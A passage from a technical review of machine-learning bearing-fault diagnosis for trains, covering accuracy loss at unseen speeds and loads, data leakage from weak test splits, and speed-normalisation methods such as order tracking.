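| 800 rpm | 27.10% | 40.49% | about 0 | 25.38% | 26.63% | 70.92% |
| 1,000 rpm | 40.64% | 50.41% | 0.21 | 30.07% | 40.72% | 57.91% |

Half of the test windows are healthy, so labelling every window healthy would give 50.03% accuracy, which is higher than the ensemble's accuracy at all three speeds. At 600 and 800 rpm, the ensemble raised a false alarm on nearly every healthy window. The accuracy and balanced accuracy uniquely determine the healthy recall at each of these two speeds.

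But the ensemble did learn something about faults. At 1,000 rpm, its recall was 0.85 for outer-ring faults, 0.60 for inner-ring faults and 0.36 for roller faults, and its balanced accuracy was about 50%, compared with 25% for always predicting "healthy". Its "healthy" predictions were correct 81% of the time, which implies that it detected about 95% of faulty windows, though not always with the right fault type. However, it also raised false alarms on 79% of healthy windows.

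If a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 79% checked each of the 64 axle-box bearings of an eight-car train once a day, it would raise about 50 false alarms a day, which would make it worthless on a railway. Its accuracy would also be lower than in the laboratory, because almost all bearings in service are healthy. If 1% of the windows came from faulty bearings, its accuracy would be about 22%.

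A threshold on vibration strength would explain the false alarms at 1,000 rpm, but not the result at 600 rpm, where it would miss faults and the ensemble instead called nearly everything faulty. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues point to the length of the windows, which cover only 0.21 of a shaft turn at 600 rpm and 0.34 at 1,000 rpm. Windows that short may contain no knock, and the fraction of a turn they cover changes with speed. They did not test longer windows.

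Logistic regression did better than both tree-based models at every speed. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues suggest that the trees learned thresholds specific to the training speeds, while a linear boundary transfers better. The gap was widest at 800 rpm, which lies between the two training speeds. At that speed, an ensemble averaging the three models scored 27.10%, while one of them scored 70.92% on its own.

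These results rest on very little independent data. Each test has 5,859 windows, but they come from only four recordings, and neighbouring windows share half their readings. A peculiarity of a single recording could therefore be mistaken for an effect of speed.

Other models lose much less accuracy on the same data. *MAJATNet* (2025) reports results for two ordinary neural networks that read raw windows of 1,024 readings and trained at only one speed. When trained at 800 rpm and tested at 600 rpm, they were 83% and 84% accurate. When trained at 1,000 rpm and tested at 600 rpm, they were 90% and 88% accurate. In *A Bearing Fault Diagnosis Method Based on Dual-Stream Hybrid-Domain Adaptation* (2025), a network trained at one speed averaged 83.5% over four changes of speed. Errors of 10 to 17% are still large, but they show that the JNU data alone do not cause the collapse in the tests of Leyva-Vazquez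 and colleagues. Much of it comes from their 12 statistics and tree-based models.

### Why 82.6% is not a fair yardstick

An earlier version of the same ensemble scored 82.6% on the JNU data, 42 points above the 40.64% result. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to the unseen speed, because several things changed between the two results.

The earlier version pooled the windows from all three speeds and tested on a random fifth of them, so the training data included every speed. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so the training data also contained near-copies of many test windows. This data leakage inflates the score.

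The processing also differed. The researchers balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates extra examples of rare classes by interpolating between similar ones. The earlier version did this before putting the 12 statistics on a common scale, so those with the largest values dominated the choice of similar examples. Isolating the effect of speed would require the same processing on both sides of the comparison and a score for seen speeds without overlapping windows.

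### Holding out a load: the CWRU data

The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) data come from a motor test rig run at loads of 0, 1, 2 and 3 horsepower. The speed drops by only about 4%, from about 1,797 rpm with no load to 1,721 rpm at 3 horsepower. With the same 12 statistics and four classes, the ensemble classified every window correctly when the load missing from training was 1, 2 or 3 horsepower. When the missing load was 0 horsepower, its accuracy was 92.27%.

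Logistic regression caused most of that loss. It scored 68.84% at 0 horsepower, whereas the random forest scored 100% and XGBoost 98.91%. Logistic regression performed best at new speeds on the JNU data but worst with a missing load here, so linear models shouldn't be assumed to be safer in general.

The test is also easy because it uses only one defect size and one recording per class at each load. According to *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), holding out a CWRU condition tests a classifier under a new operating condition but not on new bearings.

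Deng and Qu (2026), in *Bearing Single-Source Domain Generalization Fault Diagnosis Method Based on Adaptive Frequency-Domain Augmentation*, set a harder task on the same data. Their networks trained under a single load and then had to distinguish ten classes, including three defect sizes. An ordinary network without their proposed remedy averaged 97.5% accuracy when the load changed by one horsepower, 91.5% when it changed by two and 76.5% when it changed by three. The network reached only 68.2% when trained at 0 horsepower and tested at 3.

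The true losses are probably larger, because Deng and Qu trained on 80% of the windows from the training load and included the other 20% in every test set.

### Wheelset bearings from a train manufacturer

Deng and Qu also ran tests on data from a wheelset-bearing rig at CRRC Qingdao Sifang, a Chinese train manufacturer. The rig drives a wheelset axle and loads the test bearing vertically and horizontally. The bearing was healthy or had a fault in the inner ring, the outer ring or a roller. It ran at 589, 786 and 983 rpm, or about 95, 127 and 159 km/h with wheels 0.86 metres across. The table shows the ordinary network's accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

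| Trained at | Tested at 589 rpm | Tested at 786 rpm | Tested at 983 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 589 rpm | – | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| 786 rpm | 71.5% | – | 75.1% |
| 983 rpm | 60.0% | 67.8% | – |

The six scores average 78.6%, but the most important difference among them comes from the training speed. A network trained at the lowest speed lost almost no accuracy at higher speeds, while networks trained at the two higher speeds misclassified at least a quarter of the windows. Training at 589 rpm and testing at 983 rpm gave 98.0%, and the reverse gave 60.0%.

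These test sets also include leftover windows from the training speed. If all three speeds contribute equally many windows and the network classifies the leftover ones correctly, the 60.0% corresponds to about 52% at the new speed. The damage was also large, with an outer-ring defect measuring 10 by 45 millimetres. Accuracy on small, early damage could be lower.

When the network was trained at 786 rpm and tested at 983 rpm, its accuracy varied by only 0.02 points over the ten runs, which suggests that it made the same mistakes each time rather than random ones.

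### Speed gaps and direction

On the CRRC rig, when the training speed stayed the same, accuracy fell as the gap between training and test speeds grew. Training at 983 rpm gave 67.8% accuracy at 786 rpm and 60.0% at 589 rpm. On the JNU data, however, both ordinary networks in *MAJATNet* were more accurate at 600 rpm after training at 1,000 rpm than after training at 800 rpm, although the speed gap was twice as large.

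The direction of the speed change has a more consistent effect. For all three pairs of speeds on the CRRC rig, the network did better when trained at the lower speed and tested at the higher one than the other way round. *Source-free domain adaptation based on label reliability for cross-domain bearing fault diagnosis* (2025) compares nine adaptation methods on the JNU data. Eight of them scored lower going from 1,000 to 600 rpm than from 600 to 1,000 rpm, even though they could learn from unlabelled windows at the new speed.

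The same asymmetry appears in bearing data from Paderborn University in Germany. Deng and Qu's ordinary network, which had to distinguish six classes, averaged 31.5% accuracy when the speed changed from 1,500 to 900 rpm and 45.0% when it changed from 900 to 1,500 rpm. Its average over all six speed-change tests was 38.3%, compared with 82.7% over six tests in which only the load changed, even though the torque differed by a factor of seven and the radial force by a factor of two and a half.

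One plausible reason is that a fault produces weaker and fewer knocks at low speed. A window of 1,024 readings from the CRRC rig contains about 5.6 outer-ring knocks at 983 rpm and 3.4 at 589 rpm. A network trained on the strong, frequent knocks at high speed may miss a fault at low speed, whereas one trained on weak knocks should easily detect stronger ones. Deng and Qu did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the poor result for a network trained at 786 rpm and tested at 983 rpm.

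Accuracy can also drop at high speed. Liang and colleagues compared six existing models on data from their own small rig, holding out one of six combinations of speed and load at a time. The best score among these models was about 78% on each of the two combinations at 1,800 rpm, the highest speed, while the model with the highest average scored 87.2% across all six combinations. The training data still included 1,800 rpm at the other load, so the models had already seen that speed.

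In an earlier experiment, described in *Varying Speed Diagnosis of High Speed Train Bogie Rolling Bearing*, Yang, Wang and Xie (2024) put a complete high-speed train car on a roller rig, where rollers turn the wheels while the car stays in place. Each of its two bogies had one healthy axle-box bearing, one with a dented outer ring, one with a peeling outer ring and one with corrosion. The car ran at seven speeds from 50 to 350 km/h, which gives 42 ways to train a classifier at one speed and test it at another.

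Yang and colleagues applied domain adaptation, so their models had unlabelled windows from the test speed. The scores therefore show the loss of accuracy that remained after adaptation, not the loss before it. Their best-performing method usually left almost no loss. For 13 of the 14 combinations of bogie and test speed, at least one training speed gave an accuracy of 99.6% or higher.

The exception was 50 km/h in the first bogie. Training at 300 km/h gave the best result for it, ahead of the neighbouring 100 km/h, but reached only 72.8% accuracy. Training at 200 km/h reached 55.4%. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy broadly depended on the speed gap divided by the training speed, but rose or fell unpredictably for individual pairs of training and test speeds. They concluded that the difference in speed alone can't predict accuracy.

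The CRRC results support that conclusion. The network without adaptation lost far more accuracy when the speed fell from 983 to 589 rpm than when it rose from 589 to 983 rpm, although the fall is the smaller change by the measure of Yang and colleagues (0.40 versus 0.67).

The second bogie on the roller rig had the same design, types of damage and seven speeds as the first. A classifier trained on its data at 200 km/h reached 100% accuracy at 50 km/h, compared with 55.4% for the first bogie. Different bearings, mountings or sensors can therefore matter as much as a change of speed.

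## How test splits hide or reveal the failure

A classifier's test score depends on which recordings the researchers keep out of training. In a weak split, the training and test sets overlap in ways that training data and data from service will not. For example, both sets may contain slices of one recording or recordings of the same damaged bearing. This data leakage inflates the score. The table lists the common splits from weakest to strictest.

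| Split | What training and test data share | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Recording, specimen, condition, machine | Diagnosing another slice of a recording whose fault is already known |
| Repeated runs | Specimen, condition, machine | Measuring the same part again at the same speed and load |
| Whole conditions | Specimen, machine | The same part at a new speed or load |
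| Whole specimens | Conditions, machine | A replacement part in the same machine at familiar speeds |
| Whole machines or datasets | At most the type of part and fault | Another fleet, depot or test rig |

### Random windows and repeated runs

Researchers often cut a recording into overlapping windows and then pick the test windows at random. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues did this in the earlier version of their ensemble. Each window overlapped each of its two neighbours by half, and each neighbour had an 80% chance of being in the training data, so about 96% of the test windows shared readings with at least one training window.

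Cutting windows without overlap does not solve the problem. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), Vieira, Bauler and colleagues trained networks on the first 80% of each recording and tested them on the rest. The scores were still almost perfect because the bearing, the sensor, its mounting and the speed were the same in both parts.

*Fault Diagnosis for High-Speed Train Axle-Box Bearing* (2020) uses bearings from locomotive maintenance, mounted on a rolling test rig. Its 1,200 training and 1,200 test samples all come from one experiment at 200 km/h, so the test score measures how well the classifier recognises faults in bearings it was trained on, at the same speed.

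Testing at several speeds does not show how a model handles an unseen speed if the training data include all of them. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) mixes all three JNU speeds in training and evaluation, so its test cannot reveal the collapse that Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues found when they withheld one speed.

*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that one network design's score on one set of bearing data varied by about 78 percentage points when only the split changed. Keeping blocks of neighbouring readings together gave an average accuracy of 30%, where guessing among the four classes would give 25%. Individual runs ranged from 20% to 60%, which the paper attributes to a shortage of data. The highest scores, close to 100%, presumably came from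 splitting overlapping windows at random. Leakage therefore hid that the network had learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere.

Splitting by repeated runs keeps each recording whole but puts recordings of the same bearing at the same speed and load in both the training and test sets. This is easy with the Paderborn data because they include 20 recordings of every bearing in each of four operating conditions.

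### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

In a leave-one-condition-out test, the training and test sets share no recordings and no speeds or loads, but the same damaged bearing can still appear in both. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, note that the CWRU experimenters reused the same faulty bearings at every load. They cite an earlier study by Hendriks and colleagues in which networks reached 95% accuracy when the data were split by load and 53% when they were split by defect size. Each defect size is on a different bearing, so the training and test sets shared no faulty bearings in the split by size. The networks also had to diagnose defect sizes missing from training, which probably explains part of the drop.

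Every bearing has peculiarities unrelated to its fault, such as small differences in shape or in how tightly it sits in the housing. If each fault exists on only one bearing, a network can classify every training window correctly by recognising the bearing rather than the fault. Testing at a different speed or load does not expose this shortcut as long as the peculiarities remain detectable, because the same bearing carries the same fault in every condition.

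For their second dataset, Liang and colleagues measured five bearings, one healthy and four with different faults, each in six operating conditions. Their model averaged 95.33% accuracy when they withheld one condition at a time. They state that the same specimens appear in all conditions and recommend further tests with other bearings.

On the Beijing data, Liang and colleagues withheld two of the nine conditions at a time, in all 36 possible pairs, and their model averaged 97.27%. Each motor speed occurs in three conditions, so the training data always included at least one recording of every fault at each speed. The result therefore applies to new combinations of speed and load, but not to new speeds. Testing an unseen speed on these data requires withholding all three of its conditions.

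### A simulation with a known ceiling

Vieira and colleagues built a simulation in which they could calculate the best possible accuracy. It has 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings with 40 samples each. Every sample consists of 51 numbers:

- Three numbers carry information about the fault. Their average value is 0 for a healthy bearing and 1.5 for a faulty one.
- The other 48 identify the bearings, one number per bearing. Each has a base value of 8 for its own bearing and carries no information about faults.

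All the numbers also include random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best way to diagnose a new bearing is to average the three fault numbers and call the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. Averaging reduces the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations from either class. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore

Φ(1.5 · √3 / 2) = 90.30%,

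where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value.

Scores rose above this ceiling when the test samples came from bearings in the training data. This was possible only because the classifiers used the identifying numbers, which are useless on new bearings.

The leaky test also led to the wrong choice of classifier. Vieira and colleagues compared logistic regression, which can use all 51 numbers at once, with a small decision tree that checks at most three per sample. Logistic regression did better on familiar bearings because it could memorise many of them, but the tree did better on new bearings once the training data included four or more bearings. The simulation shows how the error arises but not how large it is on real machines, because Vieira and colleagues chose the strength of the identifying numbers.

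### One trained network, several test sets

Replacing a leaky split with a strict one usually also removes bearings from the training data, so a lower score could come from less varied training data rather than from eliminating the leakage. Vieira and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test set.

They scored a small neural network by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen window with a certain fault a higher score for that fault than a randomly chosen window without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the fault types for three forms of input.

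| Data | Test set | Raw signal | Spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn | New bearings | 54.3% | 61.3% | 77.0% |
| Paderborn | Training bearings in a new condition | 86.9% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| Paderborn | Training bearings, repeated runs | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn | Later part of the training recordings | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| CWRU | New bearings | 63.2% | 64.3% | 63.9% |
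| CWRU | Training bearings at a new load | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| CWRU | Later part of the training recordings | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ottawa | New bearings | 87.3% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Ottawa | Partly training bearings, with worse damage | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ottawa | Later part of the training recordings | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |

In the Paderborn tests, the networks trained on three of the four operating conditions, using 15 of the 20 recordings in each. With raw signals, their AUROC was 86.9% on the training bearings in the fourth condition but little better than chance on new bearings. Withholding only the condition would have overestimated the AUROC for a replacement bearing by almost 33 points.

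The condition-wise test would also have led to the wrong choice of input. In that test, the spectrum scored 92.3% and the envelope spectrum 87.8%, but on new bearings the envelope spectrum was better by almost 16 points.

The CWRU networks trained on three recordings, one per fault type, and were almost perfect on the same three bearings at other loads. Accuracy fell to about 63% on new bearings, but these also had a different defect size, so the result doesn't separate the effect of a new bearing from that of a new size.

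Vieira and colleagues also examined the internal features of one of these networks, which was trained on the bearings with the smallest defects. When it was tested on the same bearings at other loads, its AUROC was 100% for every fault. On the other bearings, its AUROC was 94.8% for inner-ring faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-ring faults. The features that most influenced its predictions stayed similar when a bearing's load changed, but often differed between two bearings with the same type of fault. This is strong evidence that the network had learned to recognise individual bearings.

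Leakage from familiar bearings was much smaller in the Ottawa data, at 3 to 6 points. This may be partly because the experimenters recorded every bearing both healthy and damaged, so recognising a bearing does not reveal whether it has a fault. The test also replaced only some of the new-bearing data with data from familiar bearings, and all recordings had the same speed and load.

### More bearings or more recordings

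Vieira and colleagues then trained networks on one, two, three or four bearings per fault type from the Ottawa data, adjusting the length of training so that every network processed about the same number of samples. The AUROC on new bearings rose with the number of training bearings. They found the same trend on the Paderborn data, on the HUST bearing data from Hanoi, and in a more limited comparison on the CWRU data.

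More recordings of the same bearings are a poor substitute for data from other bearings. In the main experiments, with tuned settings, the networks had 880 training recordings from Paderborn and only 36 from Ottawa, but their best average AUROC on new bearings was 79.6% for Paderborn and 93.1% for Ottawa. The Paderborn recordings came from 11 bearings in four conditions, and the networks classified them almost perfectly during training. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the type of damage.

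A detector with an AUROC near 80% can still raise many false alarms. When set to find 90% of the outer-ring faults on new Paderborn bearings, the detector also flagged 60% of the windows without such a fault. For inner-ring faults, it flagged 24%. On the Ottawa data, the corresponding figures were below 10% for inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults but 46% for cage faults.

In the tests on new bearings, a random forest that used statistics and known fault frequencies had a higher AUROC than the neural network on both the CWRU data (85.1% against 74.5%) and the HUST data (80.5% against 76.9%). Vieira and colleagues suspect that leaky tests have contributed to deep learning's reputation in this field, since larger models can memorise more.

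### How common the weak splits are

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that applied machine learning to bearing faults. They drew ten at random from 195 search results in one journal, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, and added eight from other outlets. Eight papers used random splits, nine used condition-wise splits and one did not describe its split. None used a bearing-wise split. Seventeen papers reported results of at least 97%, and the other reported more than 94%.

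The eight added papers were not a random sample, so the totals don't show the exact share for the whole field. Among the ten random picks, six used condition-wise splits, three used random splits and one gave no details. The audit's results are consistent with two earlier reviews that Vieira and colleagues cite. One found that 40 of 41 studies from 2008 to 2020 that used the CWRU data were open to this kind of bias. The other found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024.

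Some bearing-wise tests have gone well. The team that created the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy with a split that was apparently bearing-wise, and a few later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, and the reason is unclear.

### Holding out the condition and the specimen together

Leaving out a condition is necessary to find out whether a classifier can handle an unseen speed, but the test has to leave out the specimens as well to imitate a replacement bearing at that speed. Suppose a researcher has three bearings with an inner-ring fault (I1 to I3) and three with an outer-ring fault (O1 to O3), and measures all six at three motor speeds. One round of the combined test looks like this:

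| Bearings | 20 Hz | 40 Hz | 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1, I2, O1, O2 | Training | Training | Test A: known bearings, new speed |
| I3, O3 | Test B: new bearings, known speeds | Test B: new bearings, known speeds | Test C: new bearings, new speed |

With one recording per bearing and speed, there are 18 recordings. Eight are for training, four each for tests A and B, and two for test C. Repeating the tests for every speed and every choice of one bearing per fault gives 27 rounds.

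Three imaginary classifiers show why all three scores are useful. The first recognises individual bearings by their peculiarities. The second uses only the number of knocks per second and, as in the earlier example of the Beijing axle box, mistakes every outer-ring fault at 60 Hz for an inner-ring fault. The third divides the knock rate by the shaft speed. Without noise, their average accuracies are:

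| What the classifier uses | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peculiarities of the bearing | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Knocks per second | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Knocks per shaft turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier that memorises bearings would pass a condition-wise test (A), and the one that fails at a new speed would pass a bearing-wise test at familiar speeds (B). Both would fail test C, but a low score on C does not identify the cause, so a researcher also needs A and B. All three tests use the same trained model, so differences in training data cannot explain differences between the scores.

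The Paderborn data permit this test. Vieira and colleagues used 17 of its bearings: six healthy, six with natural inner-ring damage and five with natural outer-ring damage. One of the four operating conditions has a speed of 900 rpm and the other three 1,500 rpm. Withholding the 900 rpm condition and two bearings per class leaves 660 recordings for training and 120 for the combined test. *Lightweight Time-Frequency Vibration Sensing for Consumer Device Condition Monitoring* (2026) uses the Paderborn data without running this test. It splits them by bearing within a single condition and the CWRU data by load, so neither split withholds both bearings and operating conditions.

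The public rail data are less suitable for a combined test, which withholds both an operating condition and a damaged part. Such a test needs at least two damaged parts per fault and a record of which part each recording came from. A researcher can withhold a condition in the Beijing data of Qin and colleagues, but Liang and colleagues give no specimen numbers for these data, and their window counts match one recording of about ten seconds per fault and condition. Without a record of the parts, nobody can rule out that a good result on the Beijing data comes partly from the model recognising individual parts.

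The 2024 data challenge had the same limitation. According to Rico and colleagues, its initial training set had three samples for each single fault, so at least six of the nine conditions were missing from the training data for that fault. This is a demanding test of new conditions, but it does not show that the test recordings came from different parts.

The roller-rig experiment of Yang and colleagues has a more suitable design because its two bogies had separate bearings with the same types of damage. A researcher could train on one bogie at six speeds and test on the other at the seventh. But the training data would then contain only one bearing per state, so a network could not learn which features vary between bearings with the same damage.

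### Leakage through preprocessing and model selection

A strict split can still leak if researchers use the test data before or after training. For example, they might scale every signal with an average that includes the test recordings, or create artificial variants of the recordings before dividing them, so that variants of a test recording end up in training. Vieira and colleagues recommend fitting every such step on the training data alone, as Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues do when they scale their 12 statistics.

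A classifier can also identify classes from differences in how they were recorded. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues found that their earlier program had treated one CWRU inner-ring fault as two classes, "ball" and "inner", because the dataset includes it at two sampling rates. The healthy recordings were sampled at 48 kHz and the correctly labelled fault recordings at 12 kHz, so a window of 1,024 readings covered 21 milliseconds of a healthy bearing but 85 milliseconds of a faulty one. A classifier could have used that difference to detect faults, and no split by condition or bearing would have exposed the problem. The researchers corrected the classes and converted the healthy recordings to 12 kHz.

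Researchers need separate data, called a validation set, to choose between models. If this set is leaky, they cannot use it to identify the model that will work best in a new condition. Liang and colleagues took their validation windows from the same recordings as their training windows, and some of them overlap. They did not use the test conditions to choose a model, so the leakage did not directly inflate the final scores.

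The validation scores were nearly useless for comparing designs. In one task on the Beijing data, the full model scored 99.58% in validation and 99.13% in the withheld conditions. A version without its first training stage scored slightly higher in validation, at 99.69%, but only 96.30% in the withheld conditions. Another version, with different inputs, scored 99.62% in validation and 91.48% in the withheld conditions. Withholding another condition for validation would make the comparison more like the final test.

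Trying many models on the same test set and reporting the best one also inflates the score, since some will do well by chance. Vieira and colleagues therefore chose settings on five splits of the Ottawa data and tested them on 100 other splits. The average AUROC fell only from 93.24% to 93.12%, so the selection effect was small in this case. However, the splits reused the same 20 bearings in different combinations, so the final test was not fully independent. *When Labels Are Scarce* describes a cleaner safeguard for the Paderborn data, which is to set aside four bearings for a final check before any signal processing starts.

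### Railway wheels at two sites

Testing on held-out specimens doesn't show whether a classifier works at another site. Shaju, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Detection in Railroad Wheels from Impact-Induced Ultrasonic Measurements*, tested this on 22 wheelsets, 11 at MxV Rail in Colorado and 11 at a Norfolk Southern facility in Virginia. They struck each stationary wheelset with a hammer at six positions and recorded the ringing with an ultrasonic microphone. A random forest used 109 features of the sound to classify each position as belonging to a healthy or a defective wheelset.

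| Test of the random forest | Healthy recall | Defective recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wheelset held out, both sites in training | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Trained in Colorado, tested in Virginia | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

In Virginia, the classifier recognised only one of 18 healthy positions, and its balanced accuracy was slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers combined the positions into one decision per wheelset, it classified eight of the 11 wheelsets correctly. But all eight were defective, so labelling every wheelset "defective" would have done equally well.

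The change of site may not explain the whole drop. The wheelset-wise test used 21 wheelsets for training, whereas the test in Virginia used 11, only two of them healthy. As in the bearing experiments, less varied training data could have lowered the score. Shaju and colleagues did not run the comparison with equal numbers of training wheelsets.

They then replaced the random forest with thresholds on two features. One measures how quickly the ringing fades relative to its frequency, and the other measures how much the shape of the fading varies between three strikes. Thresholds from either site classified all 11 wheelsets at the other site correctly, but the researchers had chosen the second feature after examining data from both sites. When they chose it using data from only one site, the detector correctly classified eight of the 11 wheelsets at the other site, whichever site they used.

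They also repeated the choice of the second feature 22 times, each time leaving out the wheelset to be tested but using others from both sites. Of the 22 results, 21 were correct, and the balanced accuracy was 0.90. The two-feature detector therefore works well on a new wheelset from a familiar site, but its success at an unfamiliar site needs to be confirmed at a third site.

Another problem is that the healthy wheelsets in Virginia stood on rails and the defective ones on the ground, which may change how they ring. All five healthy wheelsets were also new, so a worn but safe wheel could look defective. Because the wheels were not rolling, the results do not cover changes in train speed.

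A maintenance database for a train in service may not identify each bearing, so splitting the data by machine can be more practical than splitting it by bearing. Vieira and colleagues suggest withholding whole sensors in such cases, but warn that a sensor also picks up vibrations from neighbouring bearings. It is safer to withhold a group of nearby sensors, which on a train could mean all the sensors on a bogie.

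### When a condition-wise split is the right test

A condition-wise split is useful for measuring how speed or load affects a classifier. The bearing, sensor and mounting stay the same, so a drop in the score is easier to attribute to the change in condition than in a bearing-wise or machine-wise test, where many things change at once.

A low score in a condition-wise test is also informative, because a classifier that fails at a new speed on bearings it was trained on is unlikely to do better on a replacement bearing. The collapse in scores on the JNU data is therefore a serious warning, even though those data cannot show how a classifier performs on new bearings. A high score is weaker evidence, because it could have come from recognizing the individual bearings.

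Some datasets are too limited for a stricter split. The CWRU data include only one pair of healthy bearings, so most splits will put healthy recordings from the same position in both the training and test sets. Splitting by operating condition also requires condition labels, which recordings from trains in service may lack.

The split also matches one real railway task, avoiding false alarms on a healthy bearing that the operator has already recorded at other speeds. That bearing stays on the train, so learning its peculiarities is useful. This does not apply to damaged bearings, because the depot removes a bearing once it finds the fault, and the next fault will be on a different one.

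## Removing the effect of speed before classification

Engineers can try to remove the effect of speed from the signal before classification, rather than record every fault at every speed. This suits bearing faults because a defect causes the same number of impacts per shaft turn at any speed. A classifier that uses impacts per turn therefore receives values like those in its training data, even at a speed it was not trained on.

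### From vibration to an order spectrum

The usual way to count knocks per turn has six steps, given here with the settings Liang and colleagues used on the Beijing data.

1. Cut a window from a vibration channel. They keep the strongest three channels for the gearbox and the strongest two for each axle box.
2. Filter the window to the spikiest of the 12 resonance bands, each 1.5 kHz wide.
3. Take the envelope. The Hilbert transform H shifts every frequency in the filtered signal x(t) by a quarter of a cycle. The envelope √(x(t)² + H{x(t)}²) then follows the strength of the ringing and drops the ringing itself.
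4. Apply a Fourier transform to the envelope. A damaged outer ring produces a peak at its knock rate.
5. Divide each frequency by the rotation frequency of the bearing's own shaft, which is the motor shaft for the gearbox bearing and the axle for the axle-box bearing.
6. Interpolate the result onto 768 evenly spaced orders from 0 to 16, compress it with a logarithm and rescale it to a standard average and spread.

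For an outer-ring fault in the Beijing axle box, the peaks from the three motor speeds line up like this:

| | Motor at 20 Hz | Motor at 40 Hz | Motor at 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axle rotation | 2.99 Hz | 5.98 Hz | 8.97 Hz |
| Peak in the envelope spectrum | 24.1 Hz | 48.3 Hz | 72.4 Hz |
| Peak after division | 8.07 orders | 8.07 orders | 8.07 orders |
| Position among the 768 points | 388 | 388 | 388 |

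The hypothetical classifier trained only on knock rates at shaft speeds of 20 and 40 Hz misclassified every outer-ring fault at 60 Hz as an inner-ring fault. It would classify both fault types correctly if the knock rates were expressed as orders, or multiples of shaft speed.

The filtering has to come before dividing the frequencies by the speed. A housing that rings at 5 kHz does so at every speed, but 5 kHz corresponds to 1,672 axle orders at the lowest motor speed and 557 at the highest. Dividing the raw spectrum by the speed would therefore align the knocks across speeds but move each resonance to a different order at each speed.

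Rescaling each window removes the general increase in vibration with speed that made the simple RMS threshold unreliable, but it also removes some information about the size of the defect.

### When the speed changes within the window

Dividing by a single speed fails if the train accelerates. If the accelerating metro train from the earlier example starts a one-second window at 2.99 axle turns per second, dividing by the average speed spreads the outer-ring peak across about 7.6 to 8.6 orders.

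Order tracking avoids this. A sensor gives a pulse each time the shaft reaches a known angle, and a program uses the pulses to calculate when the shaft reached evenly spaced angles in between. It then interpolates the envelope at those moments. The new signal has the same number of readings in every turn, so its Fourier transform gives orders directly. *A new procedure for using envelope analysis for rolling element bearing diagnostics* (Borghesani, Ricci and colleagues, 2013) combined envelope analysis with order tracking and extended them to periods of changing speed. The approach has since been used in machine learning. *Intelligent Defect Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings under Variable Operating Conditions* turns resampled vibration into images called order maps and trains a neural network on them.

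Trains can supply the necessary speed signal. *DG-FuseNet* uses data from metro trains in regular service, where a monitoring system records vibration at 40 kHz together with speed pulses. The data cover axle boxes, motor bearings and gearboxes and include real faults, which is unusual in this field.

Resampling also introduces errors. In *A Novel Method for Bearing Fault Diagnosis under Variable Speed*, Pei, Yue and Jiao (2023) identify interpolation errors and interference between closely spaced orders. They represent a fault by the band it fills in the envelope spectrum when the speed varies, instead of removing this smearing.

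### Speed and load as inputs

The other approach leaves the signal unchanged and gives the classifier the operating condition as a few extra numbers. The classifier can then distinguish two faults that produce the same knock rate at different speeds.

Liang and colleagues describe each Beijing condition with three ratios, which are the motor speed divided by 40 Hz and the vertical and lateral loads each divided by 10 kN. A motor speed of 60 Hz with a lateral load of +10 kN becomes (1.5, 1, 1), and 20 Hz with −10 kN becomes (0.5, 1, −1). The vertical load never changes, so the middle number is always 1 and doesn't help distinguish the conditions. According to *AttenResNet18*, a positive lateral load acts towards the motor and a negative one towards the gearbox.

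The extra inputs can include load, whose effect no simple division removes. But dividing by speed is arithmetic and holds at any speed, whereas a network has to learn from examples how the signal changes with its inputs. Three training speeds give it three examples of that relationship. At 80 Hz it would receive a speed ratio of 2, which is absent from its training data, and its output may be wrong. The network can also use the extra inputs as a shortcut. If most faulty recordings come from slow test runs and most healthy ones from normal service, it can score well by linking low speed with damage.

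### A network that uses both routes

Liang and colleagues published a model in October 2026 that combines the two. It is a transformer, a neural network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and learns how much weight each token should give to the others. This weighting is called attention.

The network receives the order spectrum of a window and a time–frequency image, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes during the window. Four "prior tokens" encode the characteristic orders of the bearing's outer ring, inner ring, cage and rollers. They first collect information from the order spectrum, and the updated tokens then collect information from the image. During training, an extra loss term, the alignment loss, pushes each prior token's attention towards the part of the spectrum around its order. A separate condition token holds the speed, the loads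 and the location of the bearing (gearbox or axle box). A further 16 layers combine everything and assign the window to one of nine classes: a healthy axle-box bearing, four faults in that bearing and four in the gearbox bearing.

They compared the network with six others on the 36 Beijing tasks, each with two conditions withheld, and on the six tasks from their own smaller rig, each with one withheld.

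| Model | Form of the signal | Beijing, 36 tasks | Second rig, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
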